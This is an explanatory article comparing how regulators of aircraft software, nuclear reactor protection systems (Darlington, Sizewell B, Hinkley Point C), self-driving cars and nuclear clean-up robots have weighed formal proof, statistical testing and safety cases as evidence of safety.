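# How regulators of drones, nuclear robots and self-driving cars weighed formal proof against testing

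## What a proof, a test and a safety case can each show

Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive automated analysis, that a program or a model of it satisfies a precisely stated property. Engineers use it mostly on software whose failure can kill people, such as the code that shuts down a reactor, flies an aircraft or brakes a car. Aviation, nuclear and road-safety regulators have traditionally relied on other evidence, chiefly tests, simulation and years of operating experience, and each has had to decide how much weight to give a proof alongside it. They reached different answers, which now serve as precedents in the debate over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

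Unlike a bolt, which wears out, a program has all its faults from the first day. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, pointed this out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program is either right or wrong relative to its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do. Chance affects when a faulty program fails, because it fails only when the outside world supplies an input that reaches the fault. An engineer can therefore reason about the program, or run it on a sample of inputs and observe how it behaves.

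### Proving a speed limit

A robot arm that works next to people might have a controller that must never command a speed above 250 millimetres per second. The controller reads the distance to the target and calculates a new speed a hundred times a second. Its last step each time is to send the motor the smaller of that speed and 250.

The proof is short. The controller outputs the smaller of 250 and another number, so no sequence of sensor readings can produce a command above the limit of 250. Testing the controller on ten million readings would not justify that conclusion.

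Real programs have thousands of branches, so computers do the checking. In model checking, a tool searches every reachable state of a model for a violation of the property. If the arm has a thousand positions, a thousand speeds and four operating modes, there are at most four million states, which a laptop can search easily. When the property fails, the tool returns a counterexample, a step-by-step path from switch-on to the violation. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) counts this among the method's main strengths. The weakness is that the number of states multiplies as the system grows. Adding a second identical arm to the same cell raises the maximum from four million states to sixteen trillion.

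In theorem proving, an engineer builds a logical argument that the property follows from stated assumptions, and a computer checks each step. The argument can cover every possible speed limit at once because it uses symbols instead of enumerating cases. This has required expertise, and a failed proof doesn't automatically produce a counterexample. The need for expertise is falling. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI systems to complete machine-checked proofs about production cryptographic code. Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean programming language and proof checker, reported that a general-purpose AI had rewritten the widely used zlib compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

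Static analysis takes the least effort of these methods. A tool reads the program without running it and looks for common defects, such as a variable that the program uses before giving it a value. It raises false alarms and misses some real faults. It also cannot check the program against what the programmer meant, so it would pass an arm controller in which somebody had typed 2,500 for 250. One stronger form, abstract interpretation, calculates a range wide enough to include every value a variable can take, and so can prove that certain defects never occur. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, research that NASA commissioned, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same example of an aircraft guidance system to show what evidence each could supply towards certification credit. A regulator gives this credit when it agrees that one piece of evidence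 satisfies a requirement, so that the applicant need not supply another.

### Where the proof stops

The proof about the arm is valid, but the specification is wrong because it limits speed in only one direction. It forbids commands above 250 but allows a command of minus 3,000, which swings the arm backwards at three metres a second. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, distinguishes correctness, which engineers judge against the written requirements, from what he calls perfection, which they judge against the requirements that should have been written. He argues that most software errors come from incorrect requirements, so the arm's flaw is not unusual.

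Even if an engineer corrects the specification, the theorem still covers only the commands sent to the arm, not the motion that could injure someone. A heavy load on a downward stroke may make the joint move faster than commanded. To prove anything about the arm's motion, the engineer needs a mathematical model of the motor, the load and gravity, and the result holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. The difference between that model and the system's real operating conditions is called the reality gap.

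In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that each ran across several networked computers and had a machine-checked proof. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. One server crashed when a client request arrived in parts, because it relied on receiving each request in a single piece. Two more bugs were in specifications and three were in the verification tools. In more than eight months, the team found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved, although three prototypes are a small sample.

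A proof about source code may not hold on the hardware that runs it. The arm's proof may treat speeds as whole numbers of any size, but a chip that stores them in 16 bits turns 32,767 plus one into minus 32,768, which passes the comparison with 250. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes the same kind of fault beneath the AI-built compression program. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program. The runtime adds 24 to the size of a requested block of memory. If the request is close to the maximum size, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the program then writes into a block that is far too short. The agent also crashed the part of the program that reads archive files, which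 nobody had verified.

A proof checker can also have this gap between a program's logical definition and the code that runs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a few lines that the proof checker Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean's logical definition of one text-slicing function gave an empty result where the compiled version gave the whole text. This mismatch produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The small core that checks logical steps was sound, and listing the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler. Lean's maintainers closed the issue in five days.

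The best-known attempt to narrow these gaps is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the binary instructions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as modelled. The developers regard this list as an advantage because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines. The bug studies support this view, since the failures clustered where the proofs ended. But the list is only useful if somebody checks the assumptions, because a proof cannot check its own.

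### Counting failure-free trials

A test of the real arm exercises the compiler, the chip, the motor and the load together, so testers don't need to model any of them. But they see only the cases they run. With statistical testing, they partly make up for this by drawing many cases from expected use and inferring how often the system fails.

The arithmetic is simple when there are no failures. If a system fails on any one trial with probability p, it survives n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence C that the true failure probability is below p must run enough trials to push that survival probability down to 1 − C, which gives

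n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence the numerator is ln 0.05, or about −3, and for small p the denominator is very nearly −p, so n is about 3/p. A system with failure rate p would get through a run of that length without failing only one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, n is about 4.6/p.

| Claim about the system | Failure-free evidence at 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 trials | about 4,600 trials |
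| Fails less than once in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 trials | about 46,000 trials |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours | about 4.6 billion hours |
| Kills less often than US drivers did in 2013 | about 275 million miles | about 420 million miles |

The top two rows suit protection systems, which sit idle until something goes wrong. They are measured by their probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails to act when needed. Testers can simulate thousands of demands in a laboratory, but UK nuclear practice also calls for evidence of excellent production, under what engineers call the two-legged approach.

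Testing is impractical for showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, a figure that comes from aviation. US rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable", and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts that at around one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby reconstructs the reasoning behind the figure. A hundred aircraft of one type fly about ten million hours over their lives, and if each has a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, one in a billion is the rate at which no such failure is expected. Three billion hours of failure-free testing would take one computer about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli calculated that even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to show a single failure, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers could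 not extrapolate from the rate at which they found and fixed bugs either. For one program with published data, the last bug they would need to find would take some 340,000 years to appear.

Road testing can provide evidence about ordinary crashes long before it can provide evidence about deaths. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and any death would raise the required mileage. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one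 would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent and represent future use, and the testers notice every failure. These conditions are hard to meet. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the mix of inputs in testing be identical to the mix in service, not just similar. In one of their examples, software has a hidden maintenance mode that never appears in its operating records. A new customer's equipment occasionally sends the combination of inputs that triggers this mode, and the software stops doing its job despite having no recorded failures. They also describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. For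 a car, the condition means that miles driven on dry motorways are weak evidence of safety in snow. It also means that testers must start counting miles again after a software update, unless somebody can argue that the change does not matter.

Evidence from proof and testing can be combined. Rushby describes work begun by Bertolino and Strigini and by Littlewood, in which an assessor estimates the probability that the software contains no fault that matters. The chance of failure is then the chance that the software is imperfect, multiplied by the chance that it fails if it is. Suppose proof and review persuade an assessor that the chance of a dangerous fault is only one in 100, and that imperfect software would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The combined figure is one failure in 100,000 demands, a much lower rate than a few thousand tests alone could support. The multiplication is valid,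 but the one-in-100 figure is the assessor's judgement, which a regulator may not accept.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says the practice grew out of responses to disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) allows evidence from facts, history, analysis, tests or judgement, so a proof has no special rank.

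For the robot arm, the top claim might be that nobody in the work cell suffers a serious injury. A claim beneath it would be that commands stay within 250 millimetres per second in either direction, with the proof as evidence. Tests would support the claim that the arm follows its commands under the heaviest permitted load, and injury data would support the claim that this speed is slow enough. This layout turns each assumption of the proof into a claim that needs its own support, and a reader can see which claims have none.

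In practice, a safety case can be complete in form and still convince only people who wanted to be convinced. Rushby notes that after a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

### Who must be convinced, and when

The practical value of a proof depends on the legal system in which it is used. In aviation, the regulator approves a design before use, against detailed rules that preserve experience but change slowly. The manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. For software, this was long DO-178B, a set of guidelines written by a consortium that included industry. Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B for the most critical software and 28 for the least critical level that has any. A revision, DO-178C, succeeded it in 2012. The FAA accepted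 the guidelines as "a means, but not the only means" of securing approval, which allowed applicants to propose proof. But an applicant who wanted to replace a test had to show that the new method met the test's intent, which the guidelines mostly did not state.

Under goal-setting regulation, the law states an outcome and the operator must argue, usually in a safety case, that it has achieved it. British nuclear and defence regulation largely works this way. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), for example, starts from a duty to make risks to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and lets contractors propose how the detailed clauses should apply to their project. A developer can therefore offer a proof even if no rule mentions proofs, but the regulator then needs staff who can identify what the theorem does not cover.

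American manufacturers self-certify that their cars meet the federal standards before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate and order a recall if a safety defect emerges. The standards were written for cars with human drivers, and Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) observe that an automated car could satisfy every one of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". No official has to accept or refuse a proof before the car is on the road, so the government may not examine the software closely until after people have died.

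## Reactor shutdown software at Darlington and Sizewell B

A nuclear reactor needs equipment that can shut it down without waiting for an operator. Engineers had long built this equipment from relays and other hard-wired circuits, but in the mid-1970s they began replacing these with computers. At the Darlington station, east of Toronto, the change led to a dispute between the utility and the regulator that delayed the plant's licence.

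Each of Darlington's four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each system has three channels that take separate measurements, and two must agree before the system trips the reactor (shuts it down automatically). *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reconstructed the case from interviews with the developers, the regulator and both sides' consultants. Ontario Hydro, the utility, gave a total of about 26,000 lines of code for the two systems, but when the surveyors asked for executable lines without comments, the count for the rod system was only 2,547.

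### Why Canada's regulator withheld approval

In 1982 the Atomic Energy Control Board (AECB), then Canada's nuclear regulator, told Ontario Hydro that it had no objection in principle to computerised shutdown. But a 1985 audit found that the developers, at the state-owned reactor company AECL, were not always following their own software plan, and the AECB's staff complained that coding had begun before anyone issued the specification. By March 1987 the staff could not tell from the documents whether the program met its requirements, and they warned that this could delay the licence.

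The AECB objected that an outsider could not read the code and documents well enough to tell whether they contained a fault that would keep the reactor running in an accident. It had not found such a fault itself. The two sides also had no standard for settling the argument. Paul Joannou of Ontario Hydro later told a US workshop that the industry had no widely accepted definition of "good enough" software (Wallace, Cuthill and colleagues, *Proceedings of the Digital Systems Reliability and Nuclear Safety Workshop*).

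In 1987 the AECB gave a research contract to David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Ontario. He recommended new documents, random testing and restructuring the program to use information hiding. In this design method, each part of a program conceals one decision, so a reader can check or change that part without tracing its effects through all the others. The AECB consulted experts in four other countries, who agreed that there might be a serious problem. Ontario Hydro's internal review concluded that the software fell short of its original design standards.

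Ontario Hydro and AECL still refused to restructure the shutdown program. They had modelled it on the hard-wired shutdown system at an older station, knew of no safety fault in it, and thought a rewrite could introduce one. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher whom the utility hired, also approved of copying the hardware's structure and found the code broadly reviewable.

In January 1989 Parnas proposed leaving the program largely as it was and inspecting it mathematically. The AECB agreed that the software would no longer block the licence if the inspection showed that the code was consistent with its specification and had no additional functions. Tests are poor evidence that there are no additional functions, because a tester has no particular reason to try the input that would trigger one.

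Kurt Asmis, who directed the AECB division responsible for the decision, explained the regulator's reasoning years later in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. Engineers who pressurise a containment building to 1.15 times its design load can expect it to hold at every lower pressure. Software, however, can behave correctly at two neighbouring inputs and fail at one between them, so Asmis called software testing "purely anecdotal". The usual engineering remedies also worked less well for software. A duplicate computer running the same program fails in the same way, and separate teams writing separate programs tend to make correlated mistakes.

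### Comparing two sets of tables

One team rewrote the English-language requirements as tables, in a style the US Naval Research Laboratory had used for the A-7E aircraft's software. A second team worked backwards from the code. Any sequence of program statements that runs to completion defines a mathematical function from the variables' values before it runs to their values afterwards. The team wrote out this function for each routine as another table, omitting temporary variables. A third team then had to show that the two sets of tables agreed.

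In a simplified, invented example, a reactor must trip when a pressure reaches 10 units. To stop the output from flickering, the system should keep its last decision until the pressure falls below 9.5. The programmer has typed "greater than 10" where the requirement is "10 or greater".

| Pressure | Output required | Output derived from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | Trip | Trip |
| Exactly 10 | Trip | Keep last decision |
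| From 9.5 to just below 10 | Keep last decision | Keep last decision |
| Below 9.5 | No trip | No trip |

The tables disagree in one row, which a random test would seldom hit. Somebody comparing them also has to ask whether the requirement meant "10 or greater", which the English version may have left unclear.

At Darlington people did all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to draw up the tables. Richard Taylor, who checked the work for the AECB, ended up writing many of the mathematical proofs independently and querying Ontario Hydro wherever the results differed. No computer checked each step, so an error could survive if the utility's team and Taylor both missed it. The inspection also did not go beyond the source code to the compilers, which translate it into machine instructions. Asmis considered the compilers reliable enough from their record in service, and relied on testing to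 catch any faults in them.

Accounts differ on how much the inspection found. According to Parnas, it exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements tables, valued the clearer requirements but thought the proofs added little beyond convincing the regulator. Craigen and colleagues concluded that the work found discrepancies and that the developers changed the code in the few cases where safety was at stake. Leveson's fault-tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous outcome and works back to what could cause it, was also useful. It found no error that would lead to a hazard but prompted 42 changes.

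### What the random tests added, and what it all cost

Random testing ran the compiled program on a computer, so it covered part of what the inspection left out. Each test was a trajectory, a series of changing sensor readings like those of a developing accident. Welbourne reports in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that about 10,000 of these ended in a successful trip. If the trajectories resembled real accidents, that many successes would support a claim of less than one failure in about 3,300 demands, at 95% confidence, by the formula for failure-free trials. That compares well with the requirement that each shutdown system be unavailable for less than a thousandth of the time, but it would not have supported the one failure in 10,000 that Welbourne understood the utility to be claiming for each system.

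Parnas was not satisfied with the testing. On a visit to the station, where the system had been under test for months, Parnas asked to see the results of one test and found a discrepancy. Staff were processing the results by hand and were several months behind. The parties also argued over whether to restart the computers periodically. A program that runs for months builds up a history in its memory, and a short test reveals little about how it will then behave. Regular restarts would limit how long each test had to be, and Ontario Hydro adopted them to some extent.

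The inspection took about 35 person-years, with as many as 30 people working on it at once. One contractor hired for six weeks stayed nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders. Ontario Hydro had originally expected computers to save it C$1 million. The shutdown computers cost C$16 million, including about C$4 million for verification. Delay cost far more, because the utility paid C$20 million in interest for every month without a licence, and the software held the licence up for at least two or three months, perhaps as long as a year.

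The AECB issued the full-power licence in February 1990. In its letter, it called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and said that Ontario Hydro should redesign it. First, by the end of April, the utility had to propose a programme for defining a proper software standard. The inspection had secured permission to run one version of the program, but the AECB still thought that the program's structure made safe changes too difficult.

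Ontario Hydro and AECL issued a joint standard that December and later rewrote the software under it, this time preparing the mathematical documents before the code. Lawford and Wassyng, describing the redesign, complain that people still cite the cost of the original exercise to dismiss the tabular method. The complaint seems fair, because much of that cost came from reconstructing documents that should already have existed, inventing the procedure along the way and doing the proofs without tools. But Asmis reports that nobody formally inspected the separate software that controls the reactor in normal operation, because the techniques were too laborious.

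### Sizewell B: checking down to the memory chip

Sizewell B, in Suffolk, was the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), the UK regulator, studied Darlington before reaching its own decision. Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, records a minister's statement that the NII had met Canadian, French and American regulators over several years to discuss such systems.

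The NII had a much larger program to consider. Welbourne, who had worked for an engineering company that helped make the case to the NII, says the program had about 100,000 lines and that demonstrating its integrity took 250 person-years. That is roughly 400 lines per person-year, compared with about 740 at Darlington, though the British figure covers document review and testing as well as code analysis. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that, while the plant was under construction, the NII would not consent to the software being operated until Nuclear Electric, the operator, had made an acceptable safety case.

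Part of that case was an analysis with MALPAS, a British static analysis tool. Besides looking for common defects, MALPAS can work out what a section of code does to its variables and compare the result with a specification, much as the Darlington teams did by hand. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes a retrospective exercise, so here too the analysts had to work with code that was already written.

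The British went further than the Canadians in checking compiled code. The NII wanted evidence that the compiled program matched the source code, whereas the AECB had left this to testing. In a 1992 paper that Ward cites, Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric described how to demonstrate that the contents of the plant's memory chips were equivalent to the source code.

Nuclear Electric also tested the system dynamically. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described a campaign planned for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the protection equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. As at Darlington, the tests fed the system random trajectories of plant signals.

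None of this work produced a failure probability that the NII regarded as proven. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the UK's nuclear safety committee, explains the regulator's reasoning in an appendix. The NII held that analysis could not yet predict whether a software-based system would meet a numerical reliability target, and that no form of dynamic testing was well enough established to show that it did. It therefore relied mainly on qualitative evidence of good engineering, under a "special case" procedure for equipment that operators cannot justify in the traditional way. It still used numbers to examine how much the plant depended on the software. An operator could vary the software's assumed failure rate in a model of the whole plant to see how unreliable the software could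 be before the overall risk became intolerable.

Littlewood and colleagues described a "present claim limit" for software of one failure in 10,000 demands. They judged recent British experience very expensive for the "rather modest integrity that was accepted". They listed the relative contributions of testing and formal proof among the open research questions, which suggests that the NII had accepted both without knowing how much each added.

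### Why the backup had no computer

The NII could accept that uncertainty because the software was not the reactor's only protection. According to Hansard (1989), the computerised primary system was to protect against all faults, and a non-computerised secondary system was also to protect against the "less unlikely" ones.

Welbourne's round numbers show why the backup covers only the more common faults. Many regulators want radioactive releases to happen less than once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can occur ten times a year, so protection against them may fail no more than once in ten million demands. Because people make mistakes in design, manufacture and operation, engineers can't credibly claim that any single system fails less often than about once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. With ten faults a year, a system that fails once in 10,000 demands would leave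 one fault unprotected every thousand years. Adding a second system that fails once in 1,000 demands reduces the combined failure rate to one in ten million, if the two fail independently. For a fault expected only once in a thousand years, the primary system alone would be enough.

Safety then depends on the two systems being independent, and countries differed over how to ensure this. Canada accepted two computerised systems with different machines, languages and ways of stopping the reaction. France backed up its computerised protection with a second computer system of a different kind. Littlewood and colleagues wrote that claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence between two software systems "are not believable". A hard-wired backup avoids most of that objection, but it has to be good enough to do its share of protecting the reactor. During Sizewell B's construction,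 The Independent reported government advisers' fears that the complex primary software might contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system would not provide enough cover.

Hinkley Point C, the nuclear station under construction in Somerset, has kept much the same arrangement. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes a MALPAS analysis of the protection software as the largest formal proof yet attempted with the tool. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has since taken over the inspectorate's work, still expects extensive tests. After an inspection in March 2024, ONR (2024) wrote that testing "plays a significant role in the safety justification" of the system. The station also has a backup that doesn't use a computer, and ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 53101* (2024) covers the preparations for the backup's factory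 tests.

### Two legs, and three ways to read them

ONR's two-legged approach retains the demands that the NII made at Sizewell B. ONR's inspectors use this guidance to judge whether an operator's safety case is adequate under the binding conditions of its site licence.

One leg is production excellence. The operator shows that the developers followed current standards, worked under a modern quality management system and tested every function of the system. If the assessment finds weaknesses, the operator must compensate with activities that target them. The other leg is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the development team check the finished software, the production process and the test programme. Their check of the finished software should be complete and preferably use different methods from the developers'.

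Both legs explicitly include testing. A proof can contribute to either, for instance as part of the "searching analysis" of the finished product, but the principles do not require one, and having one does not remove the need for testing. For bought-in devices, proof is even further from being a requirement. Kuball (2024), presenting an example framework from the operator EDF Energy, lists static code analysis as one of about a dozen independent measures an engineer can choose from, alongside commissioning tests and records of prior use. The "proof test records" on the same list are records of periodic checks that installed equipment still works, not mathematical proofs.

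The sharpest criticism of the approach comes from *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which ONR commissioned from the consultancy Adelard. Adelard's staff had contributed to both the Darlington survey and the 1998 study group. The review was about machine learning, but Adelard found that the rules for ordinary software were already unclear about what each leg is supposed to establish.

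The guidance could mean that each leg demonstrates on its own that the software is fit for purpose. Confidence would then come from reaching the same conclusion by two different routes, and a proof in one leg would corroborate a case the other had already made. It could also mean that production excellence makes the full case and the independent measures test its apparent weaknesses. An assessor would then have to examine the developers' evidence first, and would commission a proof only for the parts of the code that caused concern. Or production excellence might show only that the process and its documents were excellent, leaving the independent leg to establish that the software is fit for purpose. The case might then depend heavily on a proof about the finished code, and a gap in that proof would matter much more.

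Two inspectors could apply the same guidance to the same proof and disagree about how much depends on it. Adelard noted that the guidance was similarly vague about independence. A separate team might guard against faulty tools, a shared mindset, a failing organisation or a mistaken theory, and each requires a different kind of separation.

Adelard's other objection, which is harder to fix by redrafting, is that little theory connects the result of a technique to the property the regulator cares about. An analyst may show that a program never divides by zero, but the safety case needs a probability of failure on demand, which doesn't follow directly from that result. Standards mostly rely instead on expert judgement about which techniques suit which level of risk. Adelard accepted that such recommendations may be good policy on average, but pointed out that a particular system still needs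 its own evidence. The calculation that Rushby describes could supply part of the missing theory, but it needs an estimate of the chance that the software is imperfect, and neither the Darlington project nor the Sizewell B project produced one.

ONR has put a 2026 edition of its safety assessment principles out for consultation, so it could now say which reading it intends.

### The American exception for exhaustive tests

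The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worried less about how to show that one program was correct than about identical programs failing together, which engineers call a common-cause or common-mode failure. Four redundant channels that run the same code offer no protection against a fault in that code.

In 1993 William Russell of the NRC set out the staff's four-point position at the workshop that Wallace and colleagues recorded. An applicant had to assess the design's vulnerability to common-mode failures and show adequate diversity for each accident analysed in its safety report. If a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different means of performing that function or a suitable substitute, with documented reasons to think that the same failure would not disable both. The main control room also needed displays and controls that did not depend on the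 safety computer. None of the four points exempted an applicant who could show that the software was correct.

Branch Technical Position 7-19, the guidance that NRC staff now use to review these assessments, contains an exemption based on testing. If a device is simple enough to test exhaustively, the applicant can remove some common-cause failures from the analysis. For example, a logic device with 16 on/off inputs and no memory has 65,536 possible input combinations. A test rig running a thousand a second could try them all in about a minute, leaving no untested combination that could trigger a design fault.

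The exemption does not apply to a reactor's main shutdown logic. Lawford and Wassyng describe the redesigned rod system at Darlington as monitoring 84 variables. Formal proof can cover every combination of their values, but a rig running a million tests a second would need about 600 billion years to try them all, even if each variable could only be on or off. Real sensor readings take many more than two values.

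The NRC's exemption covers tests but not proofs, however, so an applicant who offered a proof instead would have to persuade the agency's staff case by case. A sensible reason for the difference is that an exhaustive test runs the physical device, including its compiled code and chip. That reason is weaker if the applicant also checks the machine code against the source, as Nuclear Electric did at Sizewell B. Even then, the proof would not rule out errors in the specification, though a diverse backup can still protect the plant against them.

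## Robots for nuclear clean-up and the UK regulator

Engineers at Darlington and Sizewell B could state exactly which readings had to shut the reactor down, but nobody can write such a complete specification for a robot that sorts mixed radioactive waste, because nobody can list everything it will come across. Operators want these robots to take over work that exposes people to radiation. Technicians still do much of it by hand, processing highly radioactive material in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves fixed in the wall. A leak from a glovebox would contaminate the area around them.

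ONR staff have helped to write a white paper and a set of international principles on the subject, and ONR has commissioned research and run two trial exercises with industry. None of this was a licensing decision. Formal verification was prominent in the 2021 white paper but had a much smaller role in the later work, where regulators and their consultants relied mainly on strong containment and simple conventional equipment around the AI. This is partly because the white paper covered robots that choose their actions by explicit rules, which an analyst can check, while the later work was mostly about machine learning, which has no such rules.

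### Proving the part that decides

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper for the developers of such robots. Three of its six authors worked for ONR, and the other three were university computer scientists. A nuclear robotics research hub based at the University of Manchester published it. The paper adds advice to existing standards and is not a formal ONR position.

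The authors distinguish automatic machines from autonomous ones. A thermostat is automatic because it responds to temperature without deciding anything. A robot vacuum cleaner would be autonomous if it could delay cleaning because it had worked out that somebody was asleep. In a nuclear plant, a person would previously have made that kind of decision. When software makes it, engineers can examine how the software reached it, and the authors thought it would be a waste not to.

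They advise developers to rank a robot's components by how much safety depends on each and to use the strongest methods on the most important ones. They mostly avoid the usual engineering term for this ranking, "criticality", because it has another meaning in a nuclear plant. The ranking lets a developer formally verify the component that chooses the robot's actions without verifying the whole robot.

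How easily a developer can do this depends on how the component works. In one design, called an agent, the software has a list of possible actions, each with a condition that must be true before the robot may take it. An inspection robot might have one rule to retreat when radiation is high and another to return to its charger when the battery is low. Ten such yes-or-no conditions have only 1,024 combinations, so a model checker can try them all. It might find that the rules conflict when the battery is low and the charger is in a high-radiation area, a situation a tester might never think to arrange. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore say that ease of verification should be a key factor in choosing how to build autonomy, just as it should be in choosing a programming language for safety-critical software.

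A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, contains no such list. The paper recommends using opaque machine learning only where necessary and advises against connecting it directly to the motors. It recommends placing a "governor" between them, a simpler component that checks the network's output and that engineers can analyse. Even if the network reports that the way ahead is clear, the governor can stop the arm from moving towards a wall. A governor is a type of run-time monitor, which checks a more complex component during operation and can override or stop it. Where developers use unpredictable components, the paper calls for the monitor to be verifiably correct and gives formal methods as an example of how to achieve this.

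This arrangement is attractive because a proof about the governor holds whatever the network does. But the governor can enforce only the limits it can measure. It can keep an arm away from a wall, but it may be unable to detect that the network has mistaken a flask of liquid for a block of metal.

The authors recommend that operators keep existing physical barriers at first, as a final line of defence, and remote control as a backup, so that safety does not depend on the software alone. Operators would then also have to show that the remote-control link is safe enough. People should go near the robot only after someone has shown that it cannot harm them under any circumstances, including failures. Robots should not keep learning after deployment unless absolutely necessary, since evidence about their earlier behaviour could go out of date.

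### Three kinds of evidence about one arm

Luckcuck and colleagues recommend using both proof and physical testing on the same system, with simulation in between, because a proof depends on a model and a physical test covers only a few cases. Engineers compare the results of the three methods, investigate any disagreement and then repeat the work with a better model. This approach, called corroborative verification, comes from *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2020), by Webster, Fisher and colleagues.

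To illustrate with an invented example, suppose the robot arm from the first section, which moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second, now works inside a sealed cell. A neural network picks its targets, and a governor brakes the arm whenever its tip comes within 100 millimetres of the cell wall. The white paper describes such a buffer zone and suggests validating it using the robot's reaction time and braking time at top speed. The property to prove is that the tip never touches the wall.

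If the arm moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then slows at a constant rate a, it travels

d = vt + v²/2a

before it stops. The design documents give a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 0.5 metres per second squared. The arm then stops within 88 millimetres, and the proof goes through for every target the network could choose. Engineers next simulate the arm with its heaviest load, which weakens the braking. Finally they run the real arm and find that its position sensor reports late, which doubles the reaction time.

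| Source of the figures | Reaction time | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design documents | 0.1 s | 0.5 m/s² | 88 mm |
| Simulation with the heaviest load | 0.1 s | 0.4 m/s² | 103 mm |
| Physical test with the heaviest load | 0.2 s | 0.4 m/s² | 128 mm |

The arm would hit the wall in the second and third cases. The proof was logically valid, but two of its assumptions were false. The engineers can widen the buffer to 150 millimetres and prove the property again with the measured figures. The proof can also expose faults that the tests missed. For example, a model checker might find that the governor briefly uses an old position if the controller restarts mid-movement. The testers would have found this only if they happened to restart the controller at the wrong moment.

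Physical tests take a long time to set up and can be dangerous early in development, so developers would like to test as much as possible in simulation. The white paper cites some evidence that even a crude simulation can be useful. In *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (2017), Sotiropoulos and colleagues studied 33 bugs that had occurred during a robot's field test. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, only one could not be reproduced in a low-fidelity simulation. However, the result comes from one robot, and reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering an unknown one.

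The tools can also be wrong. For example, a simulator may leave out friction, or a model may have too many states for the model checker to search. For the highest levels of assurance, the authors suggest using more than one accredited tool and comparing the types of errors each detects.

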